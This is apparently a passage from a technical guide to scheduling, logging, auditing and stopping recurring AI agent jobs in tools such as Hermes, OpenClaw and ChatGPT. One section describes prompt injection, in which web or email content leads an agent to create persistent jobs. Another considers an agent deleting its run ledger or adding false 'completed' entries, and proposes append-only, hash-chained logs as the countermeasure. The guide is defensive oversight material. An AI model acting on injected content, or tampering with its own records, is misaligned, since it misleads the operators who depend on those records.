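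Scheduled jobs should be part of that process. An administrator needs to search the registry for jobs the employee requested and for jobs that use the employee's credentials, because a colleague may have set up a job with the employee's token. The example record also needs an `owner` field that can be updated to name the person now responsible for the job, so that `requested_by` still shows who originally asked for it.

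The new owner should confirm the job as if it were new, including the account it uses and where it sends results. Until then, pausing the job is usually safest. But the backup should keep running, so the administrator should name a temporary owner for it before the developer's last day.

### Jobs that start from untrusted content

Text from a web page, an email or a document can lead an agent to store instructions that last beyond the current task. Storing them as a job can also hide where they came from. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a harness may deliver a scheduled prompt as a user message, even if its content came from a tool's output. The model may then give that content the authority of a user's request.

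Recording an instruction's provenance, or where it came from, helps prevent this. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. A user can delegate some trust, for instance by asking an agent to follow a recipe, but that trust covers only the recipe. The developer asked the dependency check to read release notes so that it could update packages. A new job suggested by those notes would fall outside that request. The harness should therefore record which outside sources the agent read before it proposed a job, and keep that record with the prompt when it is reused.

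Hermes already labels some text in this way. When a user replies to a scheduled report, Hermes marks the quoted report as a past delivery, so the agent shouldn't treat its list of actions as a new request. Reports sent without Hermes's usual header and footer don't get the label, and the label works only if the model acts on it.

*AGATE* (2026) describes a stronger approach, with authorisation and provenance checks that run outside the model. A document's claim that somebody approved an action can't create a permission. However, the checks also denied at least one operation in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. In a nightly job, a person might not notice a mistaken denial until morning.

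Confirmation helps if the harness can verify who gave it. In October, OpenClaw required a request from a listed owner or an administrator before the agent could manage any job on the Gateway. A matching display name wasn't enough. Each operation used a permission that worked once, expired after 60 seconds and belonged to that one run. These checks stop an impostor, but the owner's own request may still lead the agent to a misleading page. The owner therefore also needs to see the proposed record and the source of the idea before activating the job.

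Tool limits protect jobs that have to read outside material every night. The dependency check has no scheduling tool, so instructions in release notes can't make it use one. Its other tools also shouldn't be able to write to the job registry, and its tests should run in a sandbox because `run_tests` executes code from the repository. Hermes's prompt scan can catch hidden characters, but it may miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary language.

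If a bad job gets past these checks, an expiry date limits how long it can run. The job must not be able to extend that date or create its own replacement.

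## Recording every run, including the ones that did not happen

The `storefront` check will come due about 90 times before it expires, and the run ledger needs an entry for each time, whether or not the check ran. If the developer finds two pull requests one Wednesday, or none for a week, they will have to look in the ledger for the reason, because the job record holds only what should happen.

### Why the entry comes before the run

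After a crash, a harness can't go back and log a run that it never recorded, so it has to make the entry before the run starts. The order of its other writes matters too. Nous Research's technical notes of 1 November describe how Hermes Agent handles a job that has come due:

1. The scheduler moves the job's next run time to the following night. In the same save, it notes that tonight's 02:00 slot is still pending.
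2. It claims the job, which clears the note. From this point the run may have effects outside Hermes.
3. It adds a `claimed` row to the ledger before it starts the agent, then updates the row as the run proceeds.

Moving the next run time first keeps a job that crashes the server from starting again at every restart. But this step alone could lose a night's work if the crash came just before the claim. The note prevents that loss. If Hermes later finds a pending slot whose process has gone, it restores the 02:00 time once and treats the job as late. This is safe only before the claim, because the agent cannot have started yet.

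### Completed, failed and unknown

In the ordinary case, a Hermes attempt ends as `completed`, `failed` or `unknown`. If somebody stops a run, Hermes records it as `cancelled`.

Hermes marks a run `completed` when the agent finishes its turn, even if the work failed. If a script ran out of disk space and the agent reported the error in its reply, Hermes would count the run as a success. Nous Research therefore lets the agent declare a failure by putting an agreed marker alone on the first line of its reply. The model still has to recognise the failure and use the marker, so the prompt for the dependency check should include instructions for when to use it.

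The `unknown` status covers runs whose ending nobody recorded. Suppose the office server loses power at 02:12, while the ledger shows the check as `running`. When Hermes restarts, it looks for the process that owned the run. It compares both the process's ID and a fingerprint of its start, because operating systems reuse IDs. If the process is gone, Hermes changes the row to `unknown`.

A process can also stay alive but stop making progress. Hermes then keeps the run's `running` row for the longest of three periods: three times the agent's idle limit, the script time limit, and two hours. With the default settings these are 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, so a run that froze at 02:12 would keep its row until after 04:12. A healthy run can last longer than two hours because tool calls and streamed text count as progress.

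Hermes never reruns an unknown attempt automatically. The agent may have opened its pull request by 02:12, and a second run might open another. The developer loses little by waiting, since the check is due again the next night. Missing a night of the backup matters more, and copying the repository again does no harm. A job record could therefore include an instruction for unknown attempts, such as `rerun` for the backup and `ask` for the check.

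Operators should also check the job's state after a crash. Nous Research says in one passage that the next scheduled run goes ahead normally, but in another that some interrupted runs stay paused until an operator reviews them.

### When the harness can't write to its records

Hermes doesn't start a job if a full disk or wrong permissions would prevent it from recording the run. Otherwise, a job due at 02:00 might run but stay listed as due in the jobs file, and Hermes would run it again once somebody freed some space.

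Hermes tests the store about once a minute. When it can write to the store again, each recurring job that is still due runs once, under the usual rules for missed runs. A one-shot job also runs once, even if it is late, unless the gateway restarted during the outage.

Under this rule, the scheduled scripts that people use to warn them about full disks also won't run when the disk holding Hermes's records fills up. Hermes sends its own notice about the problem, but a team that depends on disk alerts should run them from a separate scheduler.

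### Why no ledger can guarantee that something happens exactly once

The harness can't record a pull request and mark the run `completed` in a single write, because the pull request is stored on GitHub and the ledger is a file on the office server. If the harness marked the run first and then crashed, the ledger would list a pull request that didn't exist. If the agent opened the pull request first and the server crashed before the ledger was updated, the pull request would exist without a record. Extra ledger entries shorten the period in which a crash can cause a mismatch, but they can't eliminate it.

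A harness can guarantee that it attempts the work at most once, which sometimes loses it, or at least once, which sometimes repeats it. Hermes starts a recurring job at most once for each slot and stores the slot's scheduled time with the attempt. If somebody restores an old `jobs.json` in which Tuesday's check still looks due, Hermes finds the completed row and skips the check.

Nous Research lists cases in which this protection fails. The row may date from before Hermes stored scheduled times, Hermes may have pruned it, the ledger may be unavailable, or the run may have stopped partway. Restoring an old copy of the ledger also removes the evidence of later runs. If an operator restored both files on Wednesday from Monday's backup, Hermes would probably repeat the check even though it had already run.

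The outside system can often prevent duplicates. If the agent names its branch after the slot, for example `deps/2027-01-12`, a second run can check for that branch before doing anything else. GitHub also doesn't allow a second pull request between the same two branches while the first is open. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets them recognise a repeated request. Email usually has no such check, so after a run whose outcome is unknown, a person should check the sent folder before anyone repeats the job.

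### Recording four separate times

Suppose the check on Tuesday 12 January opens a pull request, but the developer hears nothing. In an invented format that adds one line per event, the ledger could look like this:

```json
{"run":"run-5521","job":"job-3f9a12","event":"claimed","scheduled_for":"2027-01-12T02:00:00+01:00","at":"2027-01-12T02:00:41+01:00"}
{"run":"run-5521","event":"running","at":"2027-01-12T02:00:43+01:00"}
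{"run":"run-5521","event":"completed","at":"2027-01-12T02:19:05+01:00","result":"opened pull request 318"}
{"run":"run-5521","event":"delivery_failed","at":"2027-01-12T02:20:07+01:00","reason":"Telegram send timed out"}
```

The scheduled time identifies which run this was, so a run that starts at 03:30 after an outage is still recorded as the 02:00 run. The start time shows how long the job waited, and the end time shows how long the work took. With only one timestamp per run, a reader couldn't tell a check that started an hour late from one that spent an hour on failing tests. The delivery time shows why the developer heard nothing even though the run succeeded.

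Hermes and OpenClaw both record delivery separately from the run, but under different names. The Hermes column below is based on the technical notes of 1 November and the later user guide, and the OpenClaw column on its documentation of 24 October.

| What happened | Hermes job status | OpenClaw `status` and `completionStatus` |
|---|---|---|
| The run succeeded and the message arrived | `ok` | `ok`, `succeeded` |
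| The run succeeded and the message is waiting in a queue | `delivery_queued` | No separate value |
| The run succeeded and a required message failed | `delivery_failed` | `ok`, `failed` |
| The run succeeded, but the chat service returned no message identifier | `ok`, with a warning that delivery is unverified | `ok`, `unknown` |

The developer may have received a message even if its status is `delivery_failed`. If the Hermes gateway dies while sending a message, Hermes can't determine whether Telegram accepted it. Hermes records a failure, notes that the outcome is unknown, and doesn't resend the message.

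The status filter in OpenClaw's control panel uses only the result of the run, so filtering for errors misses a check that succeeded but whose message failed. To check whether the whole job worked, a script can start it with `openclaw automations run <jobId> --wait`, which returns a success code only if `completionStatus` is `succeeded`. OpenClaw also stores a reason when a job deliberately sends no message, so the silence doesn't look like a lost report.

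### Runs that start early or late on purpose

A run may be intentionally started at a different time from the one scheduled, as happens with most recurring tasks in Claude Code. In Anthropic's example, a task scheduled for 7 and 37 minutes past the hour might be delayed by 14 minutes and run at 21 and 51 minutes past.

A one-shot task set for exactly the hour or half hour can start up to 90 seconds early. A reminder set for 09:00 could therefore start at 08:58:30, and a monitoring script that treats any start before the scheduled time as an error would raise a false alarm.

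In April, OpenClaw delayed jobs that repeated at the top of the hour, such as those scheduled with `0 * * * *`, by up to five minutes. It ran jobs with a fixed hour on time, so this delay would not have affected the 02:00 check.

A ledger should store the planned delay next to the scheduled time. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a job started 14 minutes late by design or waited 14 minutes for another job to finish.

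### Retries

Each retry needs its own run ID but should keep the scheduled time of the run it repeats. Otherwise, four attempts at one nightly run could look like runs from four different nights.

Hermes limits automatic retries to failures where repeating the run should be safe. If a recurring job hits a temporary network error before making any model calls, Hermes tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, but never past the job's next scheduled time. Nous Research reasons that a run which never reached the model can't have changed anything. This is true of the agent's own actions, but a script that runs before the agent may already have changed something.

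Under its April rules, OpenClaw retried a one-shot job up to three times after a temporary error, such as a network timeout, and disabled the job after a permanent one, such as an invalid API key. A timeout can happen after the agent has already sent an email or opened a pull request, so a retry risks repeating that action. In October, OpenClaw still retried one-shot jobs after temporary errors.

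When a recurring OpenClaw job keeps failing, the minimum wait before its next run grows from 30 seconds to 1, 5, 15 and then 60 minutes. A five-minute job therefore slows to about one run an hour from its fifth consecutive failure. Its history will contain far fewer rows than scheduled runs, even though OpenClaw is working as intended.

### Missed runs and the two-hour window

Hermes's grace period for late runs, with its limits of two minutes and two hours, gives cron jobs these windows:

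| Schedule | Half the period | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Every night at 02:00 | 12 hours | 2 hours |

The window for the nightly check therefore closes at 04:00. The `catch_up_missed` setting, which is on by default, determines what happens after that.

| Server returns at | Default setting | With `catch_up_missed: false` |
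|---|---|---|
| 03:30 | Runs once, marked late | Runs once, marked late |
| 05:00 | Runs once, marked as a catch-up | Skips the run and waits for the next 02:00 |

The default result at 05:00 is one catch-up run, according to both the current Hermes user guide's section on missed runs and Nous Research's technical notes. Another passage in the guide can give the impression that a job is skipped if it is too late, because it describes missed jobs as running late "only inside a catch-up window". Scheduler code reproduced by lzw.me does skip a daily job once it is more than two hours late, but that code appears to come from an older version of Hermes.

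Users can also change the window for a single job. With `--grace-minutes 60`, a server that returned at 03:30 would be too late, and Hermes would skip the check. Adding `--catch-up on` would make Hermes run the check anyway.

Hermes records the slots it misses. Suppose the office server is off from noon on Monday until 05:00 on Thursday, and the check misses three slots. By default, the ledger then shows one catch-up run and a row marked `missed ×2`, or just a row marked `missed ×3` if catch-up is turned off. Without these rows, someone would have to compare the history with the schedule to notice the missed runs.

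Runs can be missed even without an outage. Temporal, a platform for running long workflows, can delay or skip a scheduled action because the previous one is still running. According to Temporal's *Troubleshoot missed Schedule Actions*, a delayed action can then expire if it waits too long. Temporal counts every action it skips for missing its catch-up window and advises operators to set an alert for any count above zero.

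Hermes may also block a job because of its configuration. If it detects before a run that an API key is missing, it sets the job's status to `blocked_config` and makes no model call. A ledger should record the reason for each missed run, since restarting the server won't fix a missing key.

### OpenClaw's shared task ledger

For part of 2026, OpenClaw kept one ledger of nearly all the work that agents did outside a user's main conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Background tasks* as of 28 September, the ledger covered scheduled jobs, subagents (helper agents that another agent starts), sessions with coding agents, and agent commands from a terminal, but not heartbeats. An operator could read the whole list with `openclaw tasks list`.

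A task moved from `queued` to `running` and ended as `succeeded`, `failed`, `timed_out`, `cancelled` or `lost`. OpenClaw marked a task `lost`, a status close to Hermes's `unknown`, when the program responsible for the task had had no trace of it for more than five minutes. Before marking a scheduled job `lost`, OpenClaw checked the saved run history for an ending. Only the running Gateway could decide that a scheduled task was lost. A separate command-line check could not, because it saw only its own memory and couldn't tell whether the Gateway had active jobs.

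The command `openclaw tasks audit` looked for these problems:

| Finding | What triggered it |
|---|---|
| `stale_queued` | A task had waited for more than 10 minutes |
| `stale_running` | A task had run for more than 30 minutes |
| `lost` | OpenClaw could no longer find what was running the task |
| `delivery_failed` | Delivery failed and the task's notifications were not set to silent |
| `missing_cleanup` | A finished task had no date for deleting its record |
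| `inconsistent_timestamps` | The times were impossible, such as an end before the start |

The audit could come back clean even when a scheduled report hadn't arrived. OpenClaw silenced notifications for scheduled jobs by default because the scheduler handled their delivery itself, so the audit wouldn't have listed a failed message from the dependency check. It would also have listed a healthy check as a `stale_running` error if the check spent 40 minutes running tests.

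By 23 November, OpenClaw had removed the ledger and TaskFlow, a feature that coordinated tasks with several steps, and it gives no reason for this. For scheduled jobs, the ledger is replaced by each job's own run history, which operators can still read with `openclaw automations runs <job-id>`. Other kinds of background work now manage their own execution and completion.

The change had little effect on the records of scheduled jobs, because OpenClaw already kept their run history separately and had used it to resolve doubtful entries in the ledger. But an operator now has to do more work to see everything that agents did overnight. For instance, if the dependency check started two subagents, the operator may have to look beyond the job's history to see what they did.

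### How long the history lasts

In April, OpenClaw cut a job's run log to its newest 2,000 lines whenever the file passed 2 MB. A job that runs every five minutes makes 288 runs a day, so 2,000 one-line entries cover about 6.9 days. With 500-byte entries, the log would have reached 4,000 lines, or nearly two weeks of runs, before passing 2 MB and being trimmed.

By default, OpenClaw kept the session for each isolated run for only 24 hours. When it removed an expired session, it archived the transcript, but it purged old archives on the same 24-hour schedule. If the check failed at 02:00 on Saturday, a developer who looked at 09:00 on Monday would find the failed run in the log but probably not its transcript.

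By 24 October, OpenClaw kept run history for seven days, up to 2,000 rows per job in each class of history, and still kept run sessions for 24 hours. The five-minute job kept about as much history as before, because it produces 2,016 rows in seven days, just over the limit. A nightly job would have taken more than five years to reach the old limit at one line a night, but now it keeps only about seven rows. If the developer notices on 20 January that the pull requests stopped on the 8th, the history no longer includes that night.

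OpenClaw keeps records of lost runs for the shortest time, 24 hours, even though those runs most need investigating. If it loses track of a run early on Saturday, that run's row will normally be gone by Monday morning, while the row for a successful run that night will still be there.

Hermes also limits its history of finished runs, although Nous Research gives no figure. It never removes a run that is still active.

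Teams that need longer records should copy them elsewhere before the harness deletes them. At four lines a night in the format above, 90 nights of ledger entries for the dependency check would take up well under 100 kilobytes. Transcripts are larger, but OpenClaw users can extend `cron.sessionRetention` to `7d` so that the transcript of a failed run is kept through a long weekend.

### Keeping the ledger out of the agent's reach

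Hermes treats the final state of an attempt as immutable, so its own code won't change `failed` to `completed`. But the ledger is an ordinary file, `~/.hermes/cron/executions.db`, and an agent with unrestricted terminal access under the same account could edit or delete it. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might mistake the file for an old cache and delete it.

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete existing ones. On many Linux file systems, an administrator can apply this rule to a log file with one command:

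```sh
sudo chattr +a /var/log/agent-runs.jsonl
```

Programs can then add lines to the file, but an ordinary account can't edit earlier lines, delete the file or remove the rule. This works for a log with one line per event, but not for a SQLite database. SQLite changes existing parts of its file, so the harness would have to copy each event to a separate log.

If the agent's account can also add lines to the file, the agent could add a false `completed` entry. To prevent this, a small logging program under its own account should receive events from the scheduler and write them, and the agent's tools should have no way to call it. If the agent can use `sudo`, it can bypass this separation, so the log should be on another machine or in cloud storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. The agent must not hold the credentials for either.

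A hash chain makes changes to the log easier to detect. Each line includes a hash of the line before it, so editing Tuesday's entry breaks the link to the next one. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash, and removing the last few lines leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. Sending the newest hash to a separate system each night lets a reviewer detect both kinds of change to entries logged before it was sent.

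An agent's output may contain secrets, so it is safer to put a hash of the output in an append-only log and keep the output itself somewhere an administrator can clean up. Hermes, for example, removes recognisable credentials from the messages it delivers but saves the agent's response as written. If that response contains a password, copying it to the log would leave the password there until the log expires. The hash can still show whether anyone has altered the saved text.

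### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used to screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. A scheduled agent that ranked job applicants every night would probably count as high-risk, but a dependency check for a shop's code normally would not.

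Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, which must be at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

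These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

Article 12 doesn't prescribe particular run states or append-only storage. The retention requirement is more specific, and OpenClaw's default of seven days is far too short to meet it. A company that used OpenClaw to rank applicants would have to export the relevant logs at least weekly, or daily if it also wanted to keep the lost runs and transcripts.

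## Showing people what is pending, and checking that the list is complete

The `storefront` check now has a job record and a run ledger, but most people will only see the page or command that displays them. The harness should fill in that view directly from the registry and the ledger, without a model writing any of it. The view should answer four questions: what will run, when, with what authority, and what happened last time. On the morning of 12 January, the entry for the check could look like this:

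```text
storefront dependency check (job-3f9a12)   active
Will run    "Check the dependencies of the repository in /srv/storefront..." [full prompt]
Next run    Wednesday 13 January, 02:00 Berlin time
Authority   GitHub account storefront-bot; read and edit files, run tests, open pull requests
Last run    Tuesday 12 January, 02:00: opened pull request 318; message to developer failed
```

Telegram never delivered that morning's message, so the developer would learn about the pull request from the last line. If the list had shown only names and next run times, the job would have appeared to be working normally.

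### ChatGPT's Scheduled page

ChatGPT users had a task list before June 2026, but they had to know where to find it. OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025) gives the route as Profile, then Notifications, then Manage tasks. According to Popular Science's *How to use tasks and reminders inside ChatGPT*, web users could also reach an overview from their profile picture, but someone editing a task on a phone could only pause it. Users could also find a task by returning to the conversation that contained it. An Engadget writer who reported the June update in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) said they had not known that ChatGPT could schedule anything.

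On 17 June, OpenAI began adding a page called Scheduled to the ChatGPT sidebar. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, users can see their active tasks and next run times in one place, and can pause, resume, edit or delete tasks there. By 29 August, according to OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, the page also worked as an inbox for completed runs, and opening a task showed its latest result and run history.

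ChatGPT limits the number of active scheduled tasks by plan. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) gives the limits at launch as 3 for Go, 5 for Plus, 10 for Business and Edu, and 15 for Pro and Enterprise. By late November, OpenAI had added Free users, who also get 3 tasks but can run each one at most once a day. Paused tasks don't count, so the page can list more tasks than the limit.

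A short list of tasks can still produce a lot of activity. Paid users can run a task once an hour, so 15 tasks could start 360 runs a day. A user's event-triggered tasks, such as those started by a new email, have a separate combined limit of 720 runs a day.

The page answers three of the four questions well, but not the one about authority. OpenAI sends users to Settings > Apps, where they can review the connected apps but can't see which task uses which app. A user deciding whether to keep an old task therefore has to work out from its instructions what it can access.

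The page also doesn't list everything an OpenAI customer might have scheduled. Codex automations are separate. Since 29 September, owners of ChatGPT Sites (small websites built in ChatGPT) have been able to create recurring cloud schedules under Automations, and Codex Security Cloud can scan repositories on a schedule. Also on 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, but it didn't say in its announcement whether their work appears under Scheduled.

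### Why Pulse ended at the same time

OpenAI announced the end of Pulse on the day it launched the Scheduled page, and let Pro users keep Pulse for 14 more days. Pulse chose topics based on the user's past chats, memory and feedback, researched them overnight, and presented the results as cards the next morning. Users could request topics, but they didn't have to write an instruction or set a time. The cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved or engaged with them.

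In its retirement notice, *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI says that proactive features were most useful when they were personalised and users could steer them, and that people used tasks heavily once it added them to Pulse. It suggests that former Pulse users schedule a daily briefing that draws on their earlier conversations and interests.

The briefing may contain much the same material, but it comes from a task that the user can pause, with instructions they can read or edit. OpenClaw made a similar change when it replaced inferred commitments with explicit jobs.

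ChatGPT still creates some tasks that the user didn't request. When a user connects a bank account to its Finances feature, ChatGPT may add a task called "Weekly finances update". OpenAI's help page has an entry for people who wonder where the task came from. Users can find it under Scheduled and delete it, but a "created by" field would immediately show them its origin.

### What other products show

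The table compares four other views, using descriptions from OpenAI (May 2026), Anthropic and Nous Research (November), and Microsoft (May). Microsoft's view is for an agent that monitors services on Azure, the company's cloud platform.

| View | When will it run? | What happened last time? | With what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex automations pane | Schedule | All runs, with findings in an inbox | Sandbox settings, on another page |
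| Claude desktop app | Schedule | Every run, including skipped ones | Permission mode and saved approvals |
| Hermes `cron list` | Next run, or an overdue label | Status, errors and failure streak | Not described |
| Microsoft task dashboard | Next run | Time of the last run | Autonomy level, in the edit form |

Codex sent runs with findings to an inbox called Triage and automatically archived the rest. Users could also set a filter to show every run. This helps someone with a dozen automations, because ten empty reports each morning would make it easy to miss the two that matter. But the agent presumably decides what counts as a finding. If the dependency check overlooked a vulnerable package, Codex would archive that run along with the runs that had nothing to find. The developer might notice the mistake by opening a few archived runs each month.

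Claude Code has two lists of scheduled tasks. Users can see the one inside a session by asking Claude, and Anthropic says it can hold up to 50 tasks. A loop that sets its own pace appears there as a one-shot task, so a reader could think it will run only once, although it may keep rescheduling itself for a week.

The Claude desktop app has a page that lists local and cloud tasks together. If a run didn't happen, the user can hover over its entry to see whether the computer was asleep, the previous run was still going or other scheduled tasks were already running. Each task also has an "Always allowed" panel, where the user can review and revoke its saved tool approvals. Of the views compared here, this panel comes closest to showing what a task is allowed to do, but it isn't complete, because the task's permission mode and the allow rules in the user's settings also apply.

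Microsoft's dashboard suits a team because it shows who created each task and can sort tasks by creator. An administrator could use it to find the tasks of an employee who is leaving. The dashboard's count of completed runs includes only successful ones, so if a task fails every night for a month, its count does not rise during that month.

OpenAI's Compliance API covers ChatGPT tasks but not the links that users create to share them. Someone who opens a shared link can schedule their own copy of the task. The copy is independent, so it keeps running after the original is deleted. An administrator who stops a badly written task also needs to look for copies in colleagues' accounts.

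### Overdue labels and health checks

A next run time in the past usually means that the scheduler has stopped. If the view only prints the stored time, a hurried reader may not notice that it passed seven hours ago. Hermes stops describing a run as upcoming once it is more than 15 minutes late. `hermes cron status` then shows that the run is overdue and by how long, and `cron list` and the dashboard also label it as overdue.

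The `hermes cron doctor` command checks every active job without changing anything. It looks for these problems, among others:

- a failed run or a failed delivery
- a run that started late or as a catch-up
- a next run time that is missing or more than 15 minutes in the past
- a script or working directory that no longer exists

The command exits with code 1 if it finds anything, so an operator can trigger an alert with `hermes cron doctor || alert`, where `alert` is the team's own alerting command. It is better to run the check from system cron than from Hermes, because a stopped Hermes scheduler wouldn't run it.

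The doctor command keeps reporting a late run until the job next starts on time. Suppose a power cut keeps the office server down until 03:30, and Hermes completes the dependency check late. The command will report the job until it starts on time at 02:00 the following night. If the operator runs the command every hour, it will produce about 22 alerts after the check is already done.

### Deciding when to send a message

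A job that sends no messages can also keep running unnoticed after it is no longer wanted. If the `storefront` repository moved to another team, the check could keep reading it every night and finding nothing to update, at a small cost each time. OpenAI warns that a ChatGPT task can use up a plan's allowance even when it posts nothing. But if the check sent "No updates needed" every morning, the developer would soon stop opening its messages, including any about a failed run.

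People can miss a message that arrives silently. Nous Research sends job results with a push notification by default, because users had reported briefings as missing when they had been delivered silently.

When a job fails, Hermes always alerts the user to the first occurrence of an error. It then withholds repeats of that error, but sends a reminder if the job is still failing after six hours. A different error triggers an alert immediately. Hermes treats two errors as the same if they come from the same job and their messages match, ignoring details such as capital letters and measured durations.

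The effect depends on how often a job runs:

| Job | Failed runs in a day | Alerts in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes, always with the same error | 288 | 4 |
| Every 5 minutes, failing every second time | 144 | 144 |
| Every night, with the same error | 1 | 1 |

The second job sends so many alerts because any successful run resets the rule, so an unreliable job can send more alerts than one that always fails. The nightly job sends an alert every time it fails because 24 hours is longer than the six-hour wait, which seems right for a job that runs only once a day.

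A user can also acknowledge an error, which permanently silences alerts about it for that job, even after the job succeeds again. Suppose the developer acknowledges an alert about an expired GitHub token in January and replaces the token. If the new token expires in March with the same message, the failure will appear in the run history and the health check, but Hermes will not send an alert. The developer should therefore acknowledge only errors that they do not need to be alerted to again.

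The silent default in OpenClaw's old task ledger applied only to the ledger's own notices. According to a March 2026 copy of its documentation, OpenClaw announced the result of an isolated job unless the user added `--no-deliver`. OpenClaw also sends no message when a command prints only an agreed marker, and Hermes does much the same when an agent has nothing to report.

For the dependency check, a sensible policy is to send a message only when the job opens a pull request, fails or misses a run. A weekly summary can cover the other nights, for example "7 runs due, 7 completed, 2 pull requests opened, last reviewed 4 January." The harness should calculate these figures from the ledger. The summary regularly prompts the developer to consider whether the job is still worth running, and if it doesn't arrive on Monday, that suggests the scheduler has stopped. Since people often fail to notice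 a missing message, a separate monitoring service could check for a signal each night and raise the alarm if none arrives.

### Finding jobs that the list leaves out

Everything so far concerns only jobs in the registry. Hermes's health check, for instance, reads only Hermes's jobs, so it would report no problems on a server where system cron also started three other agents. To find out whether the list is complete, somebody has to compare it with evidence from outside the registry.

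The easiest places to search are the other schedulers. On the office server, an administrator could start with these commands:

```sh
sudo grep -rEi "claude|codex|hermes|openclaw" /etc/crontab /etc/cron.d /var/spool/cron
systemctl list-timers --all
grep -rn -A 3 "schedule:" /srv/storefront/.github/workflows
```

The first command searches system cron for the names of common agents, the second lists the timers of systemd (the service manager on most Linux servers), and the third finds scheduled GitHub Actions workflows in the repository. The first command will miss a cron entry that starts an agent through a script whose name doesn't mention the agent, so the administrator also has to open any unfamiliar scripts.

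Tasks in background sessions are harder to find because each may appear only inside its own session. The administrator can ask colleagues to list their tasks, but people forget what they left running.

The model provider's usage log covers some of these gaps. It records calls to the provider whether they came from a registry, a cron entry or a forgotten session. Calls that repeat at regular times are a good sign of a scheduled job. The log is much more useful if each scheduler and each person has a separate API key, since a shared key mixes everyone's calls. The log won't show jobs that run only a script or tasks in employees' personal ChatGPT accounts. To find those, the team has to look for their effects, such as new files, pull requests or messages.

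### An example with 24 jobs and 27 patterns

Suppose the team's registry lists 24 recurring jobs. An administrator collects ten weeks of provider logs, GitHub activity and process records from the server, enough for a monthly job to appear at least twice. She sorts the activity by account, time and effect and finds 27 recurring patterns. Each of the 24 jobs matches one pattern, which leaves three patterns that match no job in the registry.

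| Unmatched pattern | Where it appears | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A pull request to `storefront` every Monday soon after 06:00 UTC | GitHub activity | A GitHub Actions workflow that starts an agent |
| 48 turns a day for the past five days, at 11 and 41 minutes past the hour | Provider log, under a colleague's key | A half-hourly `/loop` in a background Claude Code session |
| One turn each weekday shortly after 07:00 | Provider log, under the key of a Hermes profile called `research` | A side effect of a listed job |

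The workflow matters most because the developer has been relying on the payment library being excluded from updates, and the workflow's prompt doesn't exclude it. A colleague added the workflow last autumn, before the nightly check existed, to update the repository's dependencies. The exclusion has never applied on Monday mornings, when the workflow runs.

The loop runs at odd times because Claude Code adds a deliberate delay, which is the same for every run of an evenly spaced task. The loop will expire in two days, so it may need no action, but the administrator should ask the colleague what it is doing.

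The third pattern comes from one of the 24 listed jobs, a Hermes report delivered to another agent's chat. That agent treats each report as an incoming message and takes a full turn to respond, so the one job leaves two patterns in the log. The team therefore has 26 recurring jobs, not 27. The report's record should still mention the extra turn, because the second agent may act on what it receives.

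The administrator has to match jobs to patterns one by one, because the totals can agree by accident. If three of the listed jobs had stopped firing, both totals would have been 24, and comparing them would not have revealed the three extra patterns. Lists can easily contain entries that don't fire, such as Claude Code tasks copied from another folder.

After the comparison, the team should add the workflow to the registry as an external job, with its owner and a link to the workflow file. The harness can't pause it, but people looking at the list will know that it exists and where to change it. Repeating the comparison every few months would catch any jobs people have added since.

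### Research on visibility

Matching model calls and pull requests to jobs would be far easier if each one carried its job's ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines a broader version of this idea, covering three measures: identifiers showing which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring of agents' activity, and logs of it. The paper compares ways to implement each measure and considers the risks to privacy and of concentrating power. It also discusses agents that people run themselves, where no single company can see all the activity. OpenClaw and Hermes on an office server are agents of this kind. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't test how well any of the measures works.

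*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. For 25 of them, the researchers found no published results from internal safety testing. Twelve of the 30 offered no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. These figures cover only what the researchers could find documented, so an agent may have features they missed. The index also predates ChatGPT's Scheduled page.

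Neither work tested whether people can spot an unwanted job in a list of scheduled ones, and no published study appears to have done so. The case for showing authority next to each job, or for alerting once per distinct error, therefore rests on reasoning and on vendors' experience. Researchers could run a direct test without much difficulty by adding an unwanted job to a realistic list, giving different groups different views of the list, and measuring how many people find the job and how long they take.

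## Stopping pending jobs and runs in progress

Someone who finds an unwanted job in the list will probably pause it. Pausing usually affects only later runs, so it may not stop a run already in progress. There are five ways to stop a job or limit what it does, and each leaves something in place.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the job | Its future scheduled runs | The current run, with its child processes and sub-agents |
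| Delete the job | Its future runs and, in Hermes, the current run | Changes that its runs have made, and any jobs it created |
| Cancel the current run | That run, sometimes after a delay | The schedule, changes the run has already made, and possibly some sub-agents |
| Halt the scheduler | New scheduled runs of every job | Runs in progress, with their child processes and sub-agents, and jobs in other schedulers |
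| Revoke the credentials | Further use of that account, including by child processes and sub-agents | The processes themselves, changes to local files, and work under other credentials |

A child process is a program the run has started, such as a test server. None of the five actions reverses a change the run has already made, so if the dependency check has opened a pull request, somebody has to close it.

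Revoking credentials is the only one of the five that doesn't need the harness to respond. GitHub enforces it, so the developer can block `storefront-bot` from a phone even if the office server is unreachable. But every other job using the account fails too, which is a good reason to give risky jobs their own accounts.

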